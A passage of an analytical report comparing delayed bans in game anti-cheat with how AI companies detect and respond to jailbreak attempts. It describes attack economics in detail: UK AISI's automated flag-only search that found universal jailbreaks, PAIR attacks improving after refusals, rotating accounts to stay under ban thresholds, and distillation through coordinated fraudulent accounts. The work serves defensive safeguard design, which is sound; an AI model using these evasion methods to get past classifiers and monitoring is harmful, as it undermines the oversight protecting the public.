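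Valve admitted a smaller error in December 2025, and a disputed ban wave followed in January 2026. Within hours of an update, dozens of players reported bans they said they did not deserve. One was Timur Aisin, who had helped design a map that Valve had just added to the game. PCGamesN reports that VAC banned him in the middle of a match on that map, though its writer sensibly did not assume that everyone who protested was innocent. Valve confirmed in its release notes of 22 January, reproduced in AllPatchNotes' *January 22 update* (2026), that it had fixed a fault that led to wrong bans for "a small number of users" and had reversed those bans. The notes don't give the number or explain the fault.

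These bans came in waves because a change to the game or a driver reached many players at once, and they don't appear to have been deliberately delayed. A planned ban wave could also hit many honest players at once, since one faulty rule may have been adding them to the list for weeks.

Riot's mirageofpenguins reports that fewer than one in 10,000 Vanguard bans in *League* turned out to be for something other than cheating in *League*, and that Riot lifted those bans in less than 72 hours on average. Riot had banned more than 175,000 accounts for cheating at the time of that count, so the rate implies about 17 wrong bans at most.

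The figure includes only bans that Riot reversed. If only one in ten wrongly banned players convinced Riot, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000, or about 175 people. The figure also leaves out players whose accounts were stolen and used to cheat, and players who borrowed or bought a banned computer. Riot reasonably treats these as separate problems because its software did detect a cheat or a banned machine, but an honest player who bought a banned computer second-hand still loses access to the game.

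A low average error rate doesn't protect an operator from a single bad batch either. At one mistake in 10,000, Riot's burst of 35,000 bans in July 2024 would have included three or four honest players. If one faulty rule had wrongly triggered 5% of the bans, the burst would have included 1,750.

### Using the delay to check

A delay gives the operator a chance to find a faulty detection rule before banning anyone. Suppose a new rule has flagged 600 accounts, and 30 of them belong to honest players. If staff examine 60 of the flagged accounts at random, they have about a 4% chance of missing all 30. If only six of the 600 are honest, the chance of missing them all rises to 53%, so a sample this size is much less reliable for finding rules that are only slightly faulty.

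Reviewing the sample takes 20 hours at 20 minutes an account, so two people can finish in less than two days. The need for review therefore justifies a short wait before the first bans under a new rule, but not a 14-day wait, or a wait every time the operator uses a rule it has already checked.

Staff can also look for something the flagged players have in common. With Anti-Lag+, the flags would probably have started around the driver's release and come almost entirely from computers with recent AMD graphics cards. An operator that saw this pattern could hold back those bans and ask AMD about the driver.

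But silent detection also delays the complaints that help reveal wrong bans. In January 2026, players were complaining within hours. If VAC had recorded them silently and banned them 14 days later, they would not have known to complain until then. A rule that wrongly flagged 200 players a day would have flagged 2,800 before the first of them could object. The operator must therefore look for mistakes itself during the wait.

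EA uses another kind of delay to protect honest players. Before enforcing a requirement for TPM 2.0, the security chip that Vanguard also relies on, it planned weeks of warnings. The change would affect about 1.24% of active accounts, according to EA's metrics for May. EA had confirmed that most of them were evading its checks on purpose, but some belonged to honest players who needed a firmware update from their motherboard's maker. In its metrics for June, published in August, EA conceded that waiting had let the infection rate "climb slightly". The warnings alerted cheaters to the change, but also showed honest players how to avoid the block, which a secret delay could not have done.

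### Secrecy and appeals

Valve won't tell players which program caused a VAC ban, and it doesn't accept appeals. Its anti-cheat team does investigate claims of false bans, and Valve removes a ban automatically if it finds a mistake. This can work well when a fault affected many players, because the team can find the fault and clear everyone together. A player wrongly banned for a program that no other player uses has much less chance of being cleared, since he doesn't know which program to mention.

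A delayed ban makes his defence even harder. If VAC bans him on 25 March for a program it detected on 4 March, he may have removed it or forgotten that he tried it. The operator's evidence can also disappear. If an operator keeps its logs readily available for only 14 days, as Riot does in *League*, and waits three weeks before a ban, it has to save the relevant records when it flags the account. Otherwise, nobody could check the ban properly later.

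To review an appeal without revealing its methods, the operator can have a staff member who did not write the rule examine the full evidence and tell the player only the result. The operator can also compare appeal rates across rules. Cheaters appeal too, so a single appeal proves little, but if 2% of banned players normally appeal and 20% of those banned under one rule do, someone should check that rule.

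Companies may come under legal pressure to do more of this. *AI Moderation and Anti-Cheat Systems Could Become the Next Wave* (2026), an article by the US law firm Fenwick, warns that players now have more to lose from a ban, such as tournament places, streaming income or items collected over years. Fenwick suggests that studios consider whether a person meaningfully reviews decisions, how they handle and document appeals, and how long they keep records, but it doesn't think they need to disclose every detail of their detection systems. If a dispute reaches court, the player's lawyers may ask for the detection methods and for internal discussions of false positives. Even if the company had told the player nothing, it could then have to argue in court over how much to disclose.

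European law more directly requires an explanation. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they suspend or close an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. This fits a ban for abusive messages well, but it is less clear that it covers a ban for cheating, where the operator objects to software on the player's computer rather than anything the player posted.

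EU privacy law may require operators to be open even before they scan a player's computer. Alangari and Alharbi cite a legal analysis by Greidanus, who argues that an anti-cheat program generally needs the player's informed consent to look beyond the game, for example at other programs or the DNS cache. He found that most games' privacy policies and licence agreements describe their anti-cheat systems only vaguely. On his reading, a hidden check like Valve's search for cheat makers' payment servers could cause legal trouble in Europe even if every resulting ban was correct.

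## What a refusal tells a jailbreak attacker

Anyone who tries to get around a safeguard wants to know whether the attempt worked and whether anyone noticed. A cheater in a game sees immediately that his wallhack works, but he learns that he was detected only when he loses his account, so delaying the ban is enough to hide the detection.

When a safeguard classifier blocks the model's answer, a jailbreak attacker usually learns within seconds both that the attempt failed and that the company's system flagged it. The company can't hide the flag by staying silent, because the attacker is waiting for an answer.

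| | Cheater in a game | Jailbreak attacker |
|---|---|---|
| How he learns whether it worked | He sees the effect in the match | He reads the reply |
| How he learns whether anyone detected it | From a ban, sometimes weeks later | Often from the same reply |
| What the operator or company must do to hide the detection | Let him keep cheating until the ban | Give him an answer, or something that looks like one |

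An attacker can't always tell from a reply both whether his jailbreak worked and whether the company detected it. If the model itself refuses, he knows that he failed, but not whether the company recorded the attempt. If he gets a full answer, he knows that he succeeded, but a classifier may have silently flagged the conversation. Only the attacker who gets a full answer is like a cheater who keeps playing while his name is on the operator's list for the next ban wave.

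### The signals and how far a company can hide them

| What the attacker observes | What he can learn from it | Can the company hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | The attempt failed | Only by giving him some kind of answer |
| A classifier blocks the reply | The attempt failed and the system flagged it | It can make the block look like an ordinary refusal |
| The content and quality of an answer | Whether the attempt worked, if he can judge the answer | Only by changing the answer |
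| A slow reply | An extra check may have run | Yes, if other users also wait |
| A different model answers | The system probably flagged the request or the account | It can drop the notice, but not every difference between the models |
| A warning | The company has noticed him | Yes |
| A ban | The company has acted against him | It can only delay it |

Anthropic tells developers who use its Claude models a good deal about each block. A refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text, while a block by a classifier carries its own label (Anthropic, *Handle streaming refusals*). The label usually comes with the policy area, such as biology or cybersecurity, and a short explanation (Anthropic, *Refusals and fallback*). *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) noted that people using Claude Opus 4 through its API could work out which layer of protection had stopped a request. The equivalent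 in a game would be a ban message naming the detected component.

Anthropic could send the same short message whenever it blocks a request. Attackers would still know that they had failed, but they would have to work out which protection had stopped them. Honest developers would also lose useful information, because legitimate security and biology work can set off the classifiers, and details about the block help developers decide whether to reword a request or send it to another model.

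A block can also arrive partway through an answer, after the user has read the beginning. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a proposed jailbreak defence, avoids this by holding back the model's text until a parallel check has finished. The attacker then sees either the complete answer or a refusal, so he still knows whether he was refused.

The content of an answer is the hardest signal to hide, because honest users need the answer. It has become somewhat harder to interpret, however, because OpenAI trained GPT-5 to produce "safe completions", which give as much help as the model safely can, whereas older training relied more on refusals. An attacker who gets a general answer without the dangerous details has to work out whether the jailbreak partly worked or completely failed.

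Response time is easier to hide, but only if honest users wait too. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that an extra check can slow a reply and that the user may see a notice about it. According to OpenAI, the notice alone doesn't mean it has found a violation.

Suppose a company handles a million requests a day and runs a three-second check on 10,000 of them. If it delayed all the others by three seconds too, nobody could recognise a check by its timing, but honest users would spend roughly 825 more hours a day waiting. Delaying a random 5% of the others would add only 41 hours, and across all users, just 17% of slow replies would then come from a real check. But if half of an attacker's prompts trigger the check, 95% of his slow replies would come from it, so the random delays would hide almost nothing from him.

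### A change of model

A company can pass a suspicious request to a weaker model, which gives the user an answer but limits the harm. Anthropic does this openly with Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. When a classifier blocks a request in the Claude apps, a less capable model usually answers it, and the user sees a notice and a label naming that model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*.

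OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that it sent suspicious cybersecurity traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. At first, only a test version of one program notified users of the switch, although the request logs always showed which model had answered.

On 12 February, a paying customer noticed that his model had changed, though he hadn't been notified. In a forum post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), he wrote that the model had suddenly become much slower and felt very different that afternoon. He turned on logging and found GPT-5.2's name in the record. One complaint doesn't show how many people would notice such a switch, since users who noticed nothing had no reason to post. But he needed no special access, and he wasn't even testing a jailbreak. If OpenAI had removed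 the name from the logs, he would still have noticed the slower replies and the change in quality.

A user who lost access to the stronger model couldn't tell which request had caused the switch, because OpenAI was still mostly checking accounts rather than single requests. OpenAI planned to move to checking single requests. That would be fairer to honest users, because one flagged question would no longer affect all their other work, but it would also show an attacker exactly which prompt the system had flagged.

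### Warnings and thresholds

A company can withhold warnings, but OpenAI sends them. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. Many of these organisations run apps for other people, so the warning gives an honest developer time to find the customer responsible, but it also gives an attacker time to change his approach or open another account.

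A company also reveals less to an attacker if it acts only after several flags. Suppose it suspends an account after 20 flagged requests, and an attacker has sent 200 different prompts by then. He knows that the system flagged about a tenth of them, but not which ones. If the company had blocked each flagged prompt separately, he would have a complete list of them. The drawback is that the model may have answered some of those 20 prompts before the suspension.

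According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily suspend an organisation's access to its cybersecurity models once suspicious activity passes a threshold. For customers whose data it has agreed not to retain, it also blocks individual requests, presumably because it has less history to review later. If that is the reason, a company that stores less about its users has to rely more on blocking requests, which shows an attacker more about what it detects.

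### A search that saw only "flagged" or "not flagged"

An attacker can find jailbreaks even if he learns only whether a classifier flagged his prompt. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, demonstrated this with an automated search, using only whether each attempt was flagged. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the search found universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that reads requests to GPT-5.

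| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | about 660,000 | about 800,000 |
| Cost | about $330 | about $210 |
| Average score on harmful questions | 25.5%, or 68% with basic prompting strategies | 75.6% |
| Average of the best score in 50 tries at each question | 39.9%, or 80.4% with basic prompting strategies | 94.3% |

The scores measure how many specific technical details the answers contained. The questions were about biological misuse and were not used in the search, so the jailbreaks worked beyond the examples used to find them.

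A yes-or-no result gives an attacker at most one bit of information. The cheat maker with 16 components needed four bits to find the detected one. The search against Anthropic's system could collect up to 660,000 bits, at a twentieth of a cent per query. A company therefore gains little by making each refusal less informative if it allows hundreds of thousands of them.

Feedback seems to have been essential. UK AISI found that randomly generated attempts failed completely, even against basic classifiers. Human testers had spent more than 3,700 hours trying to break Constitutional Classifiers and fully succeeded only once.

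Few attackers could have repeated the search at the time. UK AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, which gave it a major advantage over an ordinary attacker.

Anthropic and OpenAI developed countermeasures against this kind of search and are working with UK AISI to test and improve them. The institute doesn't describe the countermeasures, and it withheld the code, the jailbreaks and some details of the search. It recommends batch-level monitoring, which means looking for suspicious patterns across many requests or accounts instead of judging each request alone.

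UK AISI has continued to find universal jailbreaks since then. In April 2026 it found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. Within hours it also found one for Claude Fable 5 that worked in single exchanges, and it extended that jailbreak to longer tasks within days. CNAS doesn't say whether UK AISI used the same kind of search to find these jailbreaks, so they don't show whether the February countermeasures failed.

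### Slowing the search or charging for it

A delay as long as those in games would stop such a search. Suppose the search took 1,000 rounds, each depending on the results of the one before. At one round a minute, the attacker would finish in less than 17 hours. With a 14-day wait for each round's results, he would need 38 years. A game operator can delay a ban for 14 days because no honest player is waiting for the result, but an AI company can't hold back replies that long, since most of the people waiting for them are honest.

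As of September 2026, Anthropic instead charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model writes anything, to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge covers biology, the development of competing AI models and attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, which are areas where Anthropic finds few false positives. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage, so security specialists don't pay when a classifier mistakes their work for an attack.

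The example of a refused request in Anthropic's instructions for developers is 412 tokens long. Tokens are the pieces of text by which AI companies measure usage. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, each blocked request would cost the attacker 0.4 cents, and 660,000 of them would cost about $2,700. That is eight times what UK AISI spent, enough to deter a hobbyist but probably not a criminal group. A charge also helps only if the company can collect it, which is difficult if the attacker pays with stolen cards.

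### Success after repeated refusals

*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that refusals help attackers improve their prompts. A small experiment in the appendix used PAIR, an automated attack in which one model writes a prompt, another judges the target's reply, and the first model then revises the prompt. A filter in front of the target refused requests that it judged malicious. The filter was itself a language model, instructed to work out what the user really wanted.

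The filter stopped 88% of the attacks at the first attempt. But 26% had succeeded by the second attempt, 36% by the third, 80% by the fourth and 100% by the fifth. The experiment used a random sample of 100. GPT-4.1-mini was the standard attacker and judge throughout the paper, but the researchers don't name the target model or the source of the harmful requests for this experiment.

The final 100% probably doesn't measure how strong the filter is, because Zhao and colleagues seem to have sampled only attacks that eventually succeeded. They label the results "Successful PAIR Attacks", and a larger test in the same paper supports this reading. Across 3,817 harmful requests to OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, PAIR succeeded 2.2% of the time without a filter and 0.9% of the time with what appears to be the same filter.

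The earlier steps are still informative. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the first would produce the most successes, because fewer attacks would remain for each later attempt. Among attacks that succeeded within five attempts, at least a fifth would then succeed on the first attempt, at least two-fifths within the first two, and so on.

| Attempt | Successes so far in the experiment | Lowest share expected if every attempt had the same chance |
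|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 20% |
| 2 | 26% | 40% |
| 3 | 36% | 60% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

By the third attempt, 36% of the attacks had succeeded, compared with an expected minimum of 60%. With 100 attacks, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The later prompts were better than the earlier ones, so the attacker's success didn't come only from making more attempts.

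Refusals may not have caused all of this improvement. *Gradient Cuff* (2024), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, explains that in attacks like PAIR, the attacking model works from an evaluator's comments on the target's reply. An evaluator can also criticise a vague or irrelevant answer, so the attacker might have improved even if the target had never refused. The attacker might also have improved by trying a new approach each time, knowing only that the last one had failed.

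To separate these effects, the researchers would have had to run the same attacks with a blank or unhelpful reply in place of each refusal, which they did not do. Their main experiments replace refusals with convincing false answers, which can make the attacker stop early, so those results don't isolate the effect of a refusal either. Refusals probably helped the attacker, but the experiment can't show how much of the jump from 36% to 80% they account for.

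### What attackers can learn without the company

Even if a company hid every sign of detection, attackers could still judge the answers themselves. They can test malicious software by running it, but to check instructions for making a toxin, they need enough chemistry to spot a missing step, or another model that can check the answer for them. Hiding detection therefore works best against people who know little about their subject. Those people may also need the model's help most, so confusing them is still worthwhile.

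An attacker can also practice on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. McKenzie's team prepared attacks on a stand-in system, and those attacks then succeeded on 33% of a set of especially harmful requests to a different target system. Hiding the target's refusals could not have lowered that figure, because the team had never queried the target while preparing. The target was a research system with a fairly small model, so the rate against a commercial system could be very different. But the company can't record any of the private practice, so it may see nothing until the attacker uses a finished jailbreak.

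Attackers can share results too. If a company gives a suspect slower or weaker answers, a friend with a clean account can send the same prompt and compare the replies. People who receive a finished jailbreak need even less feedback than its finder did. CNAS proposes judging how serious a jailbreak is partly by how many people can use it, from a single skilled team to anyone who can copy the prompt from a public page.

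Suppose better secrecy makes a universal jailbreak take 100 days to find instead of 10. The company gains 90 days, but if the finder then posts the prompt, 1,000 people can use it the next day without doing any tests of their own.

Publishing the prompt also gives the company a copy, much as a game operator can buy a cheat and write a signature for it. The company can train its classifier on the prompt and search its records for everyone who has used it. A group that wants to keep a jailbreak working therefore has good reason to share it privately, even though fewer people can use it.

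## Answering or refusing now, and banning later

When a classifier flags a harmful request, the company has to decide what to send back and when to close the account. It can make these decisions separately, which gives it three main policies:

- **Policy A:** answer the request, record the flag and ban the account later. This is the closest equivalent of a delayed ban in a game.
- **Policy B:** refuse immediately, but ban the account later.
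- **Policy C:** refuse immediately and ban the account after a few flags.

### How many answers each policy gives away

Suppose an attacker sends 20 harmful requests a day, and the classifier catches 95% of them, missing the rest at random. The company bans the account after 14 days under A and B, and at the third flag under C. These numbers are invented.

Under A, the attacker gets an answer to every request, which is 20 × 14 = 280 harmful answers. Under B, he gets only the answers that the classifier misses, or 280 × 0.05 = 14. Under C, he sends an average of 3/0.95 = 3.16 requests by the third flag. The classifier catches three of them, so he gets about 0.16 answers per account. On 86% of accounts (0.95³), the classifier catches the first three requests and he gets no answers.

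The next table repeats the calculation for other catch rates. Two of them come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. Those figures measure the models' own refusals, without the classifiers OpenAI uses in its products, so they are used here only as examples of a weaker and a stronger defence.

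| Share of harmful requests caught | Answers per account under A | Under B | Under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 280 | 115 | 2.1 |
| 91.5% | 280 | 24 | 0.28 |
| 95% | 280 | 14 | 0.16 |
| 99% | 280 | 2.8 | 0.03 |

Under A, a better classifier gives the company a more complete list of harmful requests, but the attacker gets just as many answers. He already has what he wanted, so he has no reason to test new prompts or try to beat the classifier the company is hiding. When the company bans him, he loses the account but keeps the 280 answers.

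A does have an advantage when the classifier misjudges a chemistry student's question, because A still answers it, whereas B and C refuse. But unless somebody reviews the flags during the delay, the student may lose the account two weeks later without warning.

The choice of policy matters only for requests that the classifier catches. An attacker with a universal jailbreak that the classifier doesn't recognise gets 20 answers a day under all three policies, until the company discovers the jailbreak some other way.

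### The price of another account

Counting answers per account may overstate C's advantage over B. An attacker who can replace his accounts instantly still sends 20 requests a day, and the classifier misses one of them, so he gets one answer a day under either B or C. Over 14 days he needs one account under B and about 89 under C, so C's advantage is the cost of the additional 88 or so accounts.

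A company can estimate that cost as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A company can argue that its model isn't capable enough to help an attacker, or that its safeguards stop people from using a dangerous capability the model does have. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind for a hypothetical company.

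The company pays testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how much time each tester spends getting past the safeguards. Constant bans would interrupt the testers and make the results erratic, so the company leaves their accounts open. Instead, it tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite the company's identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for methods the team can't legally try, presumably including the use of stolen documents.

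Suppose the second team finds that replacing an account takes two days. The table shows how long the attacker in the example would then need to collect 100 harmful answers.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts needed | 1 | 8 | 633 |
| Days spent sending requests | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Days spent replacing accounts | 0 | 14 | 1,264 |
| Total days | 5 | 114 | 1,364 |

Clymer and colleagues turn such figures into an estimate of risk with this equation:

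p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests an attacker needs, Q is the number he would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time he spends getting past them. The functions p_pre and p_post give his chance of causing serious harm after a given time, without and with safeguards. The equation means that he reaches the same chance of success as he would without safeguards, but E(r) later. In the table, r/Q is 100/20, or five days. This makes E(100) 0 days under A, 109 under B and 1,359 under C, so until the ban arrives A is equivalent to having no safeguards.

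The delay reduces risk because some people give up. Suppose 10 people a year would each work on an attack for at least two weeks, two of them would continue for 114 days, and nobody would continue for nearly four years. If they needed only 100 answers, A would stop none of them, B would stop eight and C would stop all 10.

These totals assume that the attacker replaces one account at a time. If he can buy accounts in bulk, his budget is the limit instead. Clymer and colleagues are concerned with novices who have less than $30,000. At $50 an account, the 633 accounts he needs under C would cost $31,650, just over that budget, while the eight he needs under B would cost $400. At $2 an account, C would cost only $1,266, and he could finish in 100 days. A strict ban threshold therefore does little if the company lets people open new accounts cheaply.

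The gap between A and B also depends on how many answers an attacker can use. In the example safety case, experts judge that a novice wouldn't benefit from more than three answers a day, since he spends the rest of his time on other parts of the project. Under A, he would then get 42 useful answers in 14 days instead of 280, which is still three times as many as under B. Clymer and colleagues call their risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, so it is better for comparing policies than for predicting the number of attacks.

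### Bans against an automated search

B can be much worse than C against an attacker who automates the search for a jailbreak. UK AISI's search against GPT-5's classifier took about 800,000 queries. Suppose the classifier flags half of the queries in a search that size, or 400,000. If the company bans each account at its 100th flag, the attacker needs 400,000/100 = 4,000 accounts. If the company waits a day before each ban, and each account can send 100,000 queries in that time, the attacker needs 800,000/100,000 = 8 accounts.

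At $2 an account, the search costs him $8,000 in accounts with prompt bans and $16 with delayed ones. UK AISI spent about $210 on queries for its own search, so prompt bans would make that search about 40 times as expensive, while delayed bans would add little. UK AISI notes that ordinary accounts would probably have lost access after repeated flags.

A limit on the number of queries reduces the damage from a delay:

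| Queries an account can send per day | Accounts needed with a ban at 100 flags | With a one-day delay | With a 14-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4,000 | 8 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 80 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 800 | 58 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 286 |

With a limit of 200 queries a day, the attacker collects 100 flags on the first day, so a one-day delay makes no difference. But many honest businesses send far more than 200 requests a day, so the company can't impose that limit on everybody.

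The delay gives the attacker all these extra queries and hides almost nothing from him. As long as refusals stay visible, he learns from them which prompts fail and can finish his search before the first ban.

Hiding the ban threshold does help, however. If an attacker knows that an account can collect 99 flags a week without a ban, he can stop each account at 99 and resume the next week. With 500 accounts, each sending 198 queries a week, he would finish the 800,000 queries in about eight weeks without losing an account. Keeping the threshold secret, or varying it between accounts, makes this harder and doesn't require the company to answer any harmful requests.

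### Looking across accounts

The company has to look at accounts together to catch an attacker who stays below the threshold on each one. UK AISI calls this batch-level monitoring, and counts bans for repeated flags as one example because they depend on more than one request.

The 500 accounts in the last example collect 49,500 flags a week between them. If honest users trigger one flag per 1,000 requests, 500 honest accounts sending the same number of requests would collect about 99. The difference is easy to spot once the company knows that the accounts belong together. To find that out, it can group accounts by shared features, such as payment details, network addresses, active hours, or unusual passages of text that appear in many requests. It then compares each group's flag count with the number it would expect from ordinary users.

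Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a large example. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and companies often use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using it to copy Claude, in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, and many of the individual requests looked harmless. One typical prompt, which asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

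The accounts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Anthropic also compared network addresses and request metadata, and in some cases received confirmation from other companies that had seen the same people on their services. A classifier that read one prompt at a time would have had none of this evidence.

Grouping accounts can also lead a company to ban innocent users. Thousands of students may share a university's network address, and a popular prompt copied from a website may appear in thousands of unrelated accounts. Attackers can also deliberately hide among ordinary customers. Anthropic describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with its other customers' requests. Banning every account that shares one feature could be the same kind of mistake as banning every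 player who has the same graphics driver, so a company should look for several shared features before it acts on a group.

This kind of detection takes time even if the company never waits on purpose. After ten requests, 500 coordinated accounts may look like 500 unrelated users, and the pattern may take days to appear.

### How OpenAI treats a suspicious account

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a public report on the model's safety, describes a system closest to C, although OpenAI has several responses short of a ban. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model identifies the kind of risk, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. In some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns inside Astra while it writes. If these suggest a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses its output to the user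 until another check finishes.

An account that reaches a certain level of risk may get a closer automated review, and staff sometimes examine it too. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for a programme for verified professionals, or remove access to the most advanced biology or cybersecurity features. In more serious cases, it suspends or bans the account. The thresholds differ between products and change over time, which should make them harder for an attacker to learn.

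These intermediate steps matter because an automatic ban at the third flag would remove many honest users. Suppose a user sends 20 requests a day and the classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000. The chance of three false flags in the same week is about 0.04%, or about 400 wrong bans a week among a million such users. The real number could be higher, because false flags cluster. Someone who studies viruses may ask 10 similar questions in an afternoon and trigger the classifier several times.

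OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" for work that has both harmful and legitimate uses. It also has a programme for cybersecurity defenders whose identity has been verified. For them, Astra completed 92% of a set of tasks that involved writing a test attack to prove that a security flaw was real, compared with 2.4% under the ordinary safeguards. Once honest specialists have this alternative, the company can be stricter with everybody else.

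If an account belongs to another company's app, banning it would cut off all the app's users. OpenAI lets developers include a user identifier with each request so that OpenAI can act against one person.

For accounts it considers risky, OpenAI can also switch Astra to a setting that refuses a wider range of requests. This is a better way to keep watching an attacker than A or plain B. Suppose the company limits an account to 20 queries a day after its 100th flag and bans it 14 days later. The attacker can then send at most 280 queries on top of the 200 or so he has already sent. If the stricter setting reduces the share of harmful requests that get through from 5% to 1%, he gets 2.8 answers from those 280 queries instead of 14, and the company has two weeks to look for his other accounts. The search of 800,000 queries would need about 1,670 accounts, compared with one if the company waited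 14 days without limiting his queries.

The attacker will probably notice that the model has become stricter. But he has already seen the refusals that led to the change, so the company reveals little by restricting him.

### Jailbreaks that the company discovers late

Sometimes the classifier misses a jailbreak and the company discovers it later, for example in a review of old traffic or on a public forum. The attacker doesn't know the company has found the jailbreak, so the company could keep quiet and watch who else uses it, much as Riot sometimes does with a cheat.

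Suppose the company discovers a universal jailbreak three days after an attacker starts using it, and needs one more day to update its classifier. If the attacker sends 20 requests a day, he gets 80 answers. If the company waits another 14 days to see who else uses the jailbreak, he gets 360.

A game operator can catch more users by waiting, because it may have no record of who used a cheat before it could detect it. But an AI company can usually repair its classifier first and still find past users of the jailbreak in its request records, including people who stopped before the company discovered it.

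The other reason to wait is that the repair warns the attacker, who then starts looking for a new jailbreak. The break-even formula for cheats applies here too. Suppose that with prompt repairs each jailbreak works for four days, and the attacker then needs 10 days to find a new one. He has a working jailbreak for four days out of every 14. If the company waits another 14 days, each jailbreak works for 18 days, and the delay breaks even only if it leaves him without one for 10 × (1 + 14/4) = 45 days. It is hard to see how the delay could make his search four and a half times as long, since he discovers the repair from the first refusal whether or not the company waits.

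The hypothetical company that Clymer and colleagues describe therefore updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours, using jailbreaks that its own systems have caught or that people have posted online. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets if the price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend. OpenAI says it has a team available around the clock to investigate newly discovered jailbreaks of Astra.

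### Where a delay could still help

No published proposal for delayed bans against jailbreaks seems to exist, so anyone arguing for them has to use the games industry's reasons. One is that a delay keeps the detection method secret, but visible refusals already reveal most of it. Another is that a delay gives staff time to check for mistakes. Clymer and colleagues allow for this without leaving the account active. Their hypothetical company temporarily suspends a user who repeatedly makes suspicious requests, and warns and bans him only if he continues. A wrongly suspended user loses some time, which may matter a great deal to a business, but he can appeal immediately instead of learning about the problem two weeks later.

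A delay is easier to justify when each answer does little harm and the damage comes from volume, as with spam, fraud and bulk copying of a model's answers. Even then, the company should count the losses during the wait. Suppose a fraudster uses an account to write 1,000 scam messages a day, and one message in 10,000 costs somebody $500. Over 14 days, his messages cost the public about $700. If the company has found 100 such accounts and leaves them all open, the public loses about $70,000, so the delay has to prevent more than that in later fraud to be worthwhile. An AI company also cannot recall messages that a fraudster has already emailed, whereas Instagram could quietly remove unwanted follows a day after they appeared.

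The case for delaying bans is stronger with bulk copying, because the company may need time to find all the accounts involved. Suppose it has linked 2,000 accounts to one network through a shared payment method, and finds another 500 each day while the network suspects nothing. If it bans the 2,000 immediately, the network changes its payment method and the company has to find a new link. If it waits seven days, it can ban 5,500 accounts together.

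The better choice depends on how quickly the company can find the next link, assuming the network takes equally long to replace each banned account.

| Days needed to find a new link | Accounts banned per 14 days with instant bans | With a seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14,000 | 8,600 |
| 4 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 7 | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 14 | 2,000 | 3,700 |

The wait is worthwhile if finding a new link takes more than four days. As with cheats, a company that is good at detection has less reason to wait. The harm from waiting is also tolerable here. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account. At that rate, 2,000 accounts would make 1.3 million exchanges over their lifetimes, or about 8% of the 16 million, and a seven-day wait would allow only part of that.

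However, a wave of bans can reveal how the company linked the accounts. If all 5,500 banned accounts paid with cards from one bank and none of the remaining accounts did, the network's operator will find the link in minutes. The company can make this harder by combining several detection methods in the same wave. If it bans some accounts because of their payments, others because of their network addresses and others because of their timing, the banned accounts may have no single feature in common. A second signature gives a game operator the same advantage. The company has to ban the groups together, but it only has to delay the bans for the group it found first.

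Anthropic's report shows what a company can learn while a campaign is still running. Anthropic detected MiniMax's copying before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't say it held back any bans in order to watch, so this isn't evidence of a deliberate delay. The report also names many of the signals that connected the accounts, so Anthropic didn't keep all its methods secret afterwards. It wanted other companies and governments to see the evidence, and it may have expected the networks to work out some of the signals anyway. Networks of this kind already replace each banned account with a new one.

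### A few dangerous answers

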